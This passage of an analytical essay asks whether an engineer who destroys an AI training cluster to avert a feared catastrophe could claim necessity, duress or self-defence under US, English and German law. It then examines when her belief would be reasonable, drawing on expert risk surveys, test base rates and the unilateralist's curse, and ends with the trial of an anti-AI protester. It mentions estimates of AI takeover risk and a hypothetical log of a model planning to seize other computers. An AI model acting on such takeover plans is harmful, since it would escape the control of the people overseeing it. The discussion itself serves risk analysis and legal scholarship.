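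Kenneth Simons (2008), in *Self-Defense: Reasonable Beliefs or Reasonable Self-Control?*, notes that only four American jurisdictions seem to have such a lenient test. He also reports that the English criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth has questioned whether the test satisfies the European Court of Human Rights, which has required people who kill to have "good reason" for their beliefs. In 2016 that court considered the case of Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police had shot because they mistook him for a suicide bomber. It held that the English test was not significantly different from its own.

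The rule in *Williams* probably would not help the engineer. It covers people whose force would be lawful self-defence or prevention of crime if the facts were as they believed. She believed the run was dangerous, but not that the developer was attacking anyone or committing a crime.

Her more natural plea is duress of circumstances, the usual English defence for people who break the law because of an emergency. The defendant must have acted because what she honestly and reasonably believed gave her good cause to fear death or serious injury. A sober person of reasonable firmness must also have been capable of responding as she did. In *R v Cairns* (1999), a man climbed onto the bonnet of a car while his friends followed it, shouting. The frightened driver drove off and injured him. The Court of Appeal held that the threat did not have to be real if the driver reasonably perceived one.

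The engineer's defence may still fail because of the timing. In *R v Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords held that the defendant must reasonably expect the threatened harm to follow immediately or almost immediately. The threat must also be to her, her family or someone for whom she could reasonably regard herself as responsible. A catastrophe that endangered everyone would meet this second requirement. But if the engineer expected it only after the run had finished, a court might well refuse the defence, even if she could not have delayed the shutdown.

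Ghanayim notes that the English courts have never explained why a belief must be reasonable for duress but not for self-defence. Some scholars attribute the difference to self-defence being a justification and duress an excuse. A person who believes she is justified does not intend to do anything unlawful, whereas someone under duress knows she is breaking the law and asks the court to excuse her. Yet the engineer believed she was doing the right thing, just as Williams did, so this explanation fits her case badly.

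The Criminal Damage Act 1971 has a separate rule for people who damage property to protect other property. The defendant must believe that the other property is in immediate need of protection and that what she is doing is reasonable. An honest belief is enough, even if it is unjustified. An engineer who destroyed the cluster to save other people's buildings could therefore have a defence to the property charge that she would lack if she had acted only to save their lives. That distinction is hard to defend morally. The rule would not cover the technician's injury.

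### Germany

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an act that averts a present danger to someone's life, body, freedom, property or other protected interest. The act is justified only if no milder means is available and the interest protected substantially outweighs the one harmed. These conditions must be met in fact, and the person must also know of the danger. A mistaken belief in a danger, even a reasonable one, does not justify the act.

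German law requires a real danger, but "danger" here means the prospect of harm. On the prevailing view, a court asks how likely harm would have seemed at the time of the act to an informed observer who also had any special knowledge the actor had. A training run that turned out to be harmless could therefore have been a real danger when the engineer stopped it, in which case she was not mistaken about the danger. This definition can bring German law close to the evidence-relative standard.

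German writers disagree about how much the imagined observer knows. Suppose the developer had private test results showing that the run was safe. Some writers assume the observer knows of those results and so would see no danger, which means the engineer was mistaken. Others imagine a careful expert in the engineer's position, who would still see a danger, so she was justified if the weighing of interests favoured her.

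In weighing the interests, the court must consider the degree of danger, so a 10% chance of catastrophe counts for less than a certain one. None of the other three defences deals with probability so directly. A danger can also be "present" before the harm is close, if it can be prevented only by acting immediately. This eases the timing problem the engineer would face in England. But the act must be an appropriate means of averting the danger, and it usually is not if an official procedure could have dealt with the danger in time.

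If there was no danger even by this test, German courts apply section 16, the rule on mistakes of fact. Under it, a person who doesn't know a fact that makes her conduct a crime does not commit the crime intentionally. According to Ghanayim, the courts also apply the rule to someone who wrongly believes in facts that would justify her conduct. If her mistake was careless, she can still be guilty of negligence if there is a negligence offence for the harm she caused. Germany has one for injuring a person but none for damaging property, so a careless engineer could be guilty of negligently injuring the technician but not of destroying a $2 billion cluster.

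Before a reform in 1975, German courts were stricter about necessity. A person who had not properly checked whether there was a danger could be guilty of the intentional crime. Section 35, which covers excused necessity, still works much like this. If someone acts because she wrongly thinks she is in danger, and she could have avoided the mistake, she is guilty of the intentional crime but receives a lighter sentence.

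Rules vary among the other countries Ghanayim surveys. Austria, Switzerland, Japan and Korea treat an unreasonable mistake about a justification as Germany does. In Canada and Australia, a person who makes such a mistake is liable for the intentional crime. In Poland she is also liable for the intentional crime, but the court shows leniency and may exempt her altogether.

### The engineer in all four systems

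The table assumes that a 10% chance of an enormous catastrophe is enough in principle, that she had no time to go to the authorities, and that a court would consider the catastrophe worse than the damage. In the last column, a baseless rumour has made her certain of disaster.

| | What turns on fact or the court's judgement | What turns on reasonable belief | What turns on mere belief | Verdict on the reasonable mistake | Verdict if she relied on a rumour |
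|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model Penal Code** | Which harm was greater | Nothing directly, but a reckless or negligent belief reopens liability for matching crimes | The danger and the need for the shutdown | Acquitted as justified | Probably acquitted of both crimes, as negligent at most |
| **California** | Read literally, the emergency, the alternatives, the balance of dangers and her part in causing the emergency | The need for the shutdown | The need for the shutdown, which she must also actually have believed in | Convicted if the emergency must be real; acquitted if a reasonable belief in a serious risk is enough | Convicted |
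| **England, duress of circumstances** | Whether a person of reasonable firmness could have responded as she did | The danger and its imminence | Nothing, though honest belief suffices for self-defence and for protecting property | Excused if the harm seemed imminent; otherwise convicted | Convicted, unless the rule on protecting property covers the cluster |
| **Germany** | The danger, judged in advance, the alternatives and the weighing of interests | Whether a mistaken person was negligent | Whether she acted intentionally, if there was no danger | Acquitted, as justified or for lack of intention and negligence | Acquitted of damaging the cluster; guilty of negligently injuring the technician |

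The most lenient rule in the last column comes from a model statute that few legislatures have adopted in full. An American state court would probably treat the rumour case much more harshly.

The burden of proof could matter as much as these definitions. Suppose the jurors thought there was a 40% chance that her belief was reasonable. In California she would lose, because she would have to prove that her belief was more likely than not reasonable. In England, once she had produced some evidence for her defence, the prosecution would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt, so the jury should acquit her if the other conditions were met.

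### Evidence that the belief was true

If a defence depends on what a person reasonably believed, lawyers may disagree about whether jurors should hear what was actually happening. *Justified* (Cicchini, 2026, Marquette Law Review) discusses a defendant who pleads self-defence to a battery charge. About ten minutes before the fight, several witnesses heard the alleged victim threaten to find the defendant and "end him". The judge excludes their testimony because nobody had told the defendant about the threat, so it could not have affected what he believed.

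Cicchini thinks such rulings are deeply flawed and that defendants must be allowed to prove that their belief was true as well as reasonable. He argues that evidence of the threat supports the defendant's account, helps show who attacked first and gives the jury necessary context. He also thinks excluding it interferes with the defendant's right to confront the witnesses against him.

Courts have sometimes agreed. In *Mattie M. Evans v. United States*, a federal appeal court held in 1960 that evidence of a dead man's belligerent character could support the defendant's claim that the dead man was the aggressor, even if she had not known of his character. The Indiana Supreme Court (2025) went further. A trial court had convicted a man called Turner of battery for a shooting, but had also found that the shooting was necessary in self-defence. The Supreme Court held that the state's statute therefore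 justified the shooting, and vacated the conviction.

The engineer's belief was false, but that does not defeat a defence that requires only a reasonable belief. Cicchini argues that defendants should be allowed to prove that their beliefs were true, not that they should be required to. But a prosecutor could use his argument against her. If the truth of a belief is evidence that it was reasonable, the prosecutor could argue that falsity is evidence to the contrary, and ask to show the jury an audit proving that the run was harmless.

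An audit showing that the run was harmless should only slightly change the jurors' view of how strong her evidence was. Suppose that before hearing about the audit, they think it equally likely that her evidence supported a 10% chance of catastrophe and that it supported only a 0.1% chance. A harmless run was 90% likely in the first case and 99.9% likely in the second. The audit should therefore lower the probability that her evidence supported 10% from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%. An audit proving that the run was heading for catastrophe would have raised that probability to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.001), or about 99%.

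In an ordinary self-defence case, the fact that the belief was false is much stronger evidence against the defendant's account than it is in the engineer's case. If a man says the signs indicated a 90% chance of attack, and the only alternative is that they indicated a 0.1% chance, his account might start out 50% likely to be true. Proof that nobody was going to attack him should then reduce that to about 9%. The engineer never claimed that a catastrophe was likely, so its absence does little to discredit her.

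Jurors may still give the audit too much weight, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A judge could exclude the audit's conclusion or warn the jury about it. Neither would be easy in California if the emergency has to be real, because the audit would then be direct evidence on the first of the six conditions. In any legal system, the audit would also matter more if it showed why her warning signs were misleading and that she could have discovered this before she acted.

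## When belief in an AI emergency is reasonable

Several of the legal defences require the engineer's belief to be reasonable, and on the evidence-relative view her permission to act depends on much the same thing. The story so far assumes that her evidence supported a 10% chance of catastrophe, but in a real case that would probably be the main point in dispute.

### What she knew and what she could have found out

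In the earlier example, a log shows the model planning to take over other computers. Suppose the developer has published a note explaining that such logs come from safety exercises, but the person reading the log hasn't read the note. If only the evidence she has counts, her alarm is well founded for as long as she avoids the note. Someone who wanted to stop the run could then keep her justification by being careless. This is almost as bad as letting a person escape an obligation by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth, which was Kiesewetter's complaint about the belief-relative view.

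Her evidence therefore has to include what she could have found with reasonable effort in the time she had. The developer's private test results count against her only if she could have got them with something like a telephone call. Her time starts when she first had reason to worry. An engineer with an hour left to act can't read much in that hour, but if she had already been worrying for a month, her evidence includes what she could reasonably have found during that month.

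### An ordinary careful person or an expert

When a defendant pleads self-defence, American courts usually compare the defendant with a "reasonable person in the actor's situation". *§ 18.05 Self-Defense*, another part of Dressler's textbook, traces the phrase to the Model Penal Code, whose drafters deliberately left the word "situation" ambiguous. Juries may normally consider what the defendant knew about the supposed attacker, the size and strength of everyone involved, and past experiences that could give the defendant a reasonable basis for fear. In *People v. Goetz*, a man who had once been mugged shot four youths on the New York subway after one or two of them asked him for five dollars. It was difficult to decide whether to compare him with a reasonable person or with a reasonable person who had been mugged.

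Most courts refuse to go much further than this. In *State v. Simon*, an elderly man who feared people of Asian ancestry fired at a young Asian-American man. The young man was not behaving aggressively, but the shooter assumed he was an expert in martial arts. If jurors had to imagine a reasonable person who shared those fears, almost any belief would count as reasonable.

The engineer's situation includes her knowledge of data centres and anything she has learned about AI that helps her tell dangerous runs from harmless ones, but not a general dread of AI. If years of reading about catastrophe have made every large run look dangerous to her, that reading is closer to Simon's fear than to useful experience. Her fear also wouldn't be reasonable just because many people share it. The textbook mentions evidence that people, and white people most of all, wrongly see a weapon more often when an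 unarmed man is black than when he is white, and the fact that this mistake is common doesn't make it more reasonable.

An AI researcher in the engineer's place should meet the standard of a careful AI researcher, who would know, for instance, which tests often give misleading results. The engineer isn't an AI researcher, so nobody can expect her to read the results as one would. But a careful person knows the limits of her expertise. A visitor who smells gas in a hospital should raise the alarm and may help to clear the ward, but he shouldn't start cutting pipes. Similarly, the engineer's lack of expertise is a reason to consult someone before doing $2.3 billion of damage. It can excuse her for not consulting anyone only if there was nobody to ask or no time.

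### What experts and forecasters estimated in 2026

If she looked for expert opinion in late 2026, she would find a great deal of it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, along with members of the public. The panel's survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises, also included superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Respondents gave separate answers for a world where AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers and a world where, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

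| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimates were much higher for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

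MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from late 2025, set the threshold for a catastrophe between these two, at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. In it, 272 international experts used the Delphi method to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. They judged that 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continued.

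Earlier surveys also found wide disagreement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar helped write up, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the median expert in the field gave 12%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger reports estimates of human extinction from any cause by 2100 of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 answered several versions of a question about the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Their median answer was 5%, or 10% for one version, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that such speculation distracts people from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes.

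An engineer who wants to cite a survey has to match its question to the catastrophe she fears. In the earlier table of her options, the catastrophe cost 1,000 units of $115 million, or $115 billion, which is close to the lower limit for the smaller disasters. Experts put the probability of such a disaster by 2050 above one half, but most of those disasters would have nothing to do with a training run, so she can't simply use that probability for the catastrophe she fears.

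### Christiano's warning and METR's assessment

Paul Christiano is a better source for her fear than any survey. He pioneered the training of AI models on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as describing a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. On a podcast that month he described the danger as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the three-year risk near 50% if the AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes,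 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

The median expert on the panel was much less worried, giving a 1% chance of mass death by 2030 even if progress is rapid. The two estimates concern different events, because a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. The panel also answered earlier, in May and June, before much of the evidence that Christiano relied on had appeared.

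Part of that evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Its researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models.

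Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from its public version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" it.

This evidence concerns the speed of research and bears only indirectly on whether a given run will end in catastrophe. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct a danger. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, though it thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. An engineer who cited the assessment but left out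 the review would be using evidence selectively.

The assessment also shows how much better an insider's evidence can be. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. The engineer couldn't have seen that material. She could reasonably trust METR's main conclusions, but that trust wouldn't support a more alarming conclusion that METR didn't draw. Much of the material had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it were unsure what it showed.

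Well-informed outsiders had been wrong about the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Greenblatt's estimate may well have been reasonable when he made it, but someone who relied on it in December for an important decision without looking at the November assessment would have been careless.

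### From a general forecast to one training run

Christiano's 10% covers everything all developers might do in a year. If twenty frontier runs took place that year and shared the risk equally, each would have about a 0.5% chance of leading to a takeover. This assumption is crude, because one or two runs might carry most of the risk and a takeover might begin long after training ends. Still, an engineer who accepts Christiano's warning would need evidence about her own run before she had reason to put its chance of leading to a takeover at 10%.

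Suppose the evidence is an alarm from a safety test. One run in a hundred is dangerous, meaning it would end in catastrophe if nobody stopped it. The test gives an alarm for 90% of dangerous runs and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 1,000 are dangerous, and the test gives an alarm for 900 of them. The other 99,000 are harmless, but the test gives an alarm for 5% of those, or 4,950. So 900 of the 5,850 alarms, about 15%, are for dangerous runs.

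People often find this surprising. They hear that the test gives a false alarm only 5% of the time and conclude that an alarm is 95% likely to be right. They have overlooked how many more harmless runs there are. The rarer the danger, the less an alarm means:

| Dangerous runs in every 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
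| 500 | 450 | 4,975 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

If she started at 0.5%, as in the version based on Christiano's figure, this test would raise her probability to about 8%, close to the 10% in the original story. So her estimate could be reasonable, but only if she had both a serious general forecast and a fairly good test.

It would be hard to know how good the test was. Developers can measure false alarms by running it on models they are confident are harmless. To measure how often it catches dangerous models, they would need models that would have caused a catastrophe. They can plant faults in a model and check whether the test finds them, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

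A second alarm from another test of the same quality would raise the probability from 15% to about 77% if the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If both depend on the same faulty log, the second alarm would barely raise it.

### What high stakes change

An alarm that is probably false may still be worth acting on. In the table of her options, the shutdown is a loss of 20 units and the catastrophe a loss of 1,000. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1,000*p*, which exceeds 20 when *p* is above 2%. This leaves out milder options and any extra weight for the rights of the people harmed. At 15%, she has reason to stop the run even though 85% of such alarms are false. At 1.8%, the figure in the last row of the table above, the chance is slightly too low to give her a reason.

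So she needs to reasonably believe only that the chance of a catastrophe is above the threshold, not that one is coming. The threshold is lower for worse catastrophes.

But high stakes also mean she should take more care before acting. Suppose her estimate is 10% and she could first run a second, independent test that detects 90% of dangerous runs and gives false alarms for 5% of harmless ones. If the test gives an alarm, the probability rises to about 67% and she shuts down the cluster. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 1.2%, which is below the threshold, and she leaves the run alone.

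A dangerous run would then cost 20 units nine times in ten and 1,000 units once in ten, or 118 on average. A harmless run would cost 20 units one time in twenty, or 1 on average. Her expected loss is a tenth of 118 plus nine-tenths of 1, which is 12.7 units. It was 20 without the test, so the test is worth up to 7.3 units, or about $840 million.

If she were about to unplug equipment worth $2,300 to avert a loss of $115,000, the same calculation would make the test worth about $840. The odds are the same, but what counts as reasonable effort grows with the stakes. An engineer who stops a $2 billion run without taking an afternoon to do the checks available to her is careless, even if her estimate happens to be correct.

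Urgency limits how long she should spend checking. If waiting for the result increased the chance of being too late by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point, the expected harm from the delay would exceed the expected benefit of the test. The engineer in the original story had to act at once, so she may have met the standard with very little checking. Someone who only felt that there was no time would need a reason to believe it.

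The calculation gives a strange answer if the catastrophe is much worse, say 10,000 units of harm. Even after a reassuring result, the remaining 1.2% chance would mean about 116 units of expected harm, far more than the 20 from the shutdown. She would stop the run whatever the test showed, so the test would have no value to her. Yet this is when the developer would most want her to look again, because no ordinary evidence of safety could change her mind. If she has to destroy other people's property on her own judgement, it seems fair to require her to find out what she can, if only because she might discover that her initial 10% estimate was mistaken.

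### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If the catastrophe would cost a million units, roughly a year's output of the world economy, the threshold falls to one in 50,000. If she counts the loss of all future generations, the threshold becomes too small to estimate. Almost anyone could then use this arithmetic to justify destroying almost anything, since hardly any belief about AI is known to have a probability below that threshold.

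Philosophers call a case of this kind Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow with an astronomically large benefit. The man thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But however unlikely he thinks the stranger is to keep the promise, the stranger can name a benefit large enough to make up for the low probability. Most people think the man should keep his wallet.

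When the chance of catastrophe is as small as one in 50,000, shutting down the cluster may be just as likely to cause the catastrophe she fears as to prevent it, because the work might shift to a less careful developer. The two possibilities would then cancel out, and she has no evidence about which is more likely. This is less of a problem at 10%, because it would take an unusual argument to show that stopping a run was 10% likely to cause a catastrophe.

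But she can't ignore every small probability. If 100,000 workers at different sites each neglected a one-in-50,000 risk of disaster, we should expect two disasters. Whether a risk falls below a fixed cut-off also depends on how we divide it up, since a danger that is above the cut-off over a year may be below it on each day.

Requiring stronger evidence seems better than setting a minimum probability. An aircraft engineer who knows from long records that a part fails once in 50,000 flights would be right to ground a plane over it. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from a training run at one in 50,000 usually means that she can't rule it out, and her evidence would support one in five million equally well. On an evidence-relative standard, a figure that her evidence doesn't support can't justify her action, however bad the outcome would be.

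### When experts differ by a factor of ten

She should check that experts actually disagree before she tries to settle their disagreement. In the panel's table, the median expert's estimates for the same kind of catastrophe run from 0.08% to 10%, a factor of 125, entirely because they are for different dates and speeds of progress.

Some disagreements are real, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 22 participants who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put it at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project and could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance or misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

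The track records of superforecasters and experts don't show which group has better judgment either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares predictions from the 2022 tournament with what had happened by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well over 38 questions. Success on questions that resolve in three years is also only weak evidence about who is right on a question that resolves in 2100.

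Suppose two experts have examined the engineer's run, and one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 0.12%. The ordinary average of their estimates is about 10%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is about 1.5%. It treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equal errors. If the threshold for stopping the run is 2%, she should stop it if she uses the ordinary average, but not if she uses the geometric mean.

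The ordinary average is right if she thinks one of the experts has understood the run and the other hasn't, and she can't tell which. There is then a one-half chance that the risk is 20%. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both have made rough guesses that could easily be several times too high or too low. She can ask the experts how they reached their figures to help her choose between the two methods.

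With an ordinary average, the higher estimate largely determines the result. The probability reaches 2% once she gives the pessimist about a 9.5% chance of being right, so she could leave the run alone only if she were more than 90% sure that the optimist was right. This is a reason to take a minority of worried experts seriously, but it also makes it easy to go wrong, because in a large enough field she can nearly always find someone with an alarming estimate. A careful person decides whom to trust before she knows what they think, or at least applies the same tests to experts who agree with her and experts who don't.

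She also has to avoid counting the same evidence several times. In November 2026 she could have read three experts, Christiano, Cotra and Mowshowitz, whose opinions seemed to confirm her fears. Cotra and Mowshowitz were both commenting on METR's assessment, and Constantin reports that Christiano cited it too. Christiano's opinion adds something because he had other reasons, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. Even so, the three opinions together support her fears much less than three independent investigations would.

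If a milder option is available, the disagreement between the pessimist and the optimist may hardly matter. Delaying the run and reporting her evidence had an expected loss of 2 + 48*p* units. With the pessimist's figure, delay has an expected loss of 11.6 units, against 20 for the shutdown and 200 for doing nothing. With the optimist's, it has an expected loss of about 2.1, against 1.2 for doing nothing. Delay is therefore the best option if the pessimist is right, and its expected loss is less than one unit more than that of doing nothing if the optimist is right. An engineer who could delay but chose the shutdown because a respected expert was frightened would have misused the expert's opinion. Christiano called on developers to pause their work on algorithms, and Constantin notes that he admitted few people agreed with him. He didn't suggest that individual employees should stop runs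 on their own.

### The only person willing to act

Even a careful engineer may belong to a group in which someone often makes a mistake. Suppose that twenty people could each stop a harmless run, and that each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm and would act on it. Each person then has a 95% chance of doing nothing, so the chance that all twenty do nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one of them stops the run is therefore about 64%.

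*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg 2016) describes a problem that can arise when several people can each take an action that affects all the others, and all want only the common good. If each person relies on her own judgement, somebody will act more often than is best, because the decision falls to whoever is most convinced. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) starts from a similar effect in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less.

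If nobody else who could stop the run is willing to, the engineer should therefore suspect her own judgement. We can estimate how much by applying the earlier test to people. Suppose that one run in a hundred is dangerous and that each person who examines a run becomes alarmed about 90% of dangerous runs and 5% of harmless ones. Given her own alarm, the probability that the run is dangerous is about 15%. Then she learns that a colleague has independently examined the same evidence and is not alarmed. The chance of this is 10% if the run is dangerous and 95% if it is harmless, so her probability should fall to about 1.9%, which is below the 2% threshold. With three such colleagues, it would fall to about 0.02%.

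These figures depend on why the colleagues have not acted. They may be alarmed too, but afraid of prison or of losing their jobs. If only one alarmed person in ten would act, and nineteen other people have examined the run without acting, her probability falls only from 15% to about 3%, which is still above the threshold. She learns far more by asking one colleague what he thinks than by noticing that nineteen have done nothing.

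Independence can also fail because people rely on the same source. If all twenty would trust one faulty test report, the chance that somebody wrongly stops the run may be close to 5% rather than 64%, but in that 5% of cases all twenty will agree that the run is dangerous. Their agreement would look like strong confirmation but add almost nothing to the evidence in the report. Likewise, if the nineteen others all work for the developer and have heard the same reassuring presentation, their lack of concern is about as much evidence of safety as the presentation alone.

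Or she may have evidence that the others have never seen. Their inaction then shows little about the run, but she can show them the evidence. If they remain unconvinced, she has learned something, and if they agree, she is no longer acting alone. The engineer in the original story had no time for this, but she could still have asked herself how many other people could have seen what she saw, and why none of them had raised the alarm.

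Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, and points out that their 2016 paper concedes this. People who defied a consensus have sometimes done a great deal of good. The objection is strongest for acts that others can examine and respond to afterwards, such as publishing a discovery or revealing a crime, and much weaker for an irreversible shutdown. We also tend to remember the lone dissenters who were right, so the historical record may make lone dissent look better than it is.

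The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose twenty companies could each start a run that is in fact dangerous, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them starts it is again about 64%. If a company goes ahead after its competitors have rejected a similar design as too dangerous, it has the same reason to doubt itself as an engineer who is alone in wanting to stop. If the engineer knew about those rejections, she would have better evidence of danger than her own alarm.

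## Trials of people who said they were preventing a catastrophe

In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher who had helped block OpenAI's doors because she feared AI would lead to human extinction. She did far less damage than the engineer but planned to use the same defence.

### The chained doors at OpenAI

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, which wants a permanent international ban on AI development, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, the police told the protesters they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. Kaufmyn and others refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

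It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, the public broadcaster KQED reported. Before fastening the chain, Kaufmyn's co-defendant Guido Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat. At a press conference that November, Kaufmyn said they believed there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". They readily admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial partly to publicise their cause.

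Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. The defence had served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre. A court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, but Kaufmyn hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the necessity defence.

Kaufmyn cited Altman's public remark that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us". She could use the remark to argue that her belief was reasonable without calling him as a witness. His testimony could have added his private views, but she had never heard them, so they would have mattered mainly if she had to prove that the danger was real.

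The jury heard from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about the dangers of AI, but still found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the conviction on 9 June 2026.

According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business-interference count because of First Amendment problems, which concern free speech and not whether AI is dangerous. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail and expected to serve seven. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She went to jail in August and is apparently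 the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

### Whether the jury considered necessity

The public accounts don't make clear whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity. When the trial began, Kaufmyn was still saying "if we get the necessity defense", and neither the District Attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions a ruling. An Israeli report, ynet's *The First in the World* (2026), says the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. The jurors may have considered the defence and rejected it, or this may be the reporter's interpretation of the verdict.

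Russell's testimony makes it more likely that necessity was at issue for at least part of the trial, since his views on AI had little bearing on whether Kaufmyn had blocked a door. But a judge can hear expert evidence and then withdraw the defence, as happened in Washington state in 2016 to the Delta 5, five climate protesters who had blocked an oil train. The judge let experts testify about climate change, then told the jury not to consider necessity because the defendants had not shown that they lacked reasonable legal alternatives.

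If Kaufmyn's jury considered necessity, the verdict doesn't show which condition she failed to meet. Suppose four jurors thought there was no emergency, four thought she had legal alternatives, and four thought the chain would achieve nothing. All twelve would vote to convict, even though eight accepted that there was an emergency. Because California puts the burden of proof on the defendant, a juror could also reject the emergency merely because they were unsure about it.

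Her defence would have been weak even if her fears were justified. A danger one to three years away leaves time to lobby legislators or go to court. Reichstadter answered that "no one knows how close that edge is". This is a serious objection to a strict imminence requirement, because once people can see that the danger is close, it may be too late to prevent it. But if an unknown deadline were enough, people could break the law at any time. A better test, used in German law, would be whether the danger can be prevented only by acting now. Kaufmyn would have struggled to show that this particular Saturday was the last chance to act.

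Chaining the door of a closed office also probably could not have slowed OpenAI's work. Reichstadter said that the group's blockades had attracted attention around the world, which might eventually have led politicians to act. But the group could have sought attention by protesting legally on the sidewalk, though fewer reporters might have noticed. The chain did not stop the work, and a sidewalk protest would not have either. After her conviction, Kaufmyn described a legal alternative when she said that the group was turning to the politicians in City Hall because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

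The engineer's case is stronger on all these points, so a court could not easily reject her defence without considering how dangerous the run was.

No one has shown that Kaufmyn was mistaken, either. The period she named in November 2025 runs until November 2028, and even if it passes safely, there may still have been a credible risk.

### Nuclear bases and climate protests

English courts faced a similar argument in *R v Hill and Hall*, decided in 1988. Two women had hacksaw blades and meant to use them to cut the fence of an American naval base in Wales. They argued that the base would attract a Soviet nuclear strike that would destroy nearby homes, including their own. They thought that if enough people cut the fence, the Americans would decide the base was insecure and leave.

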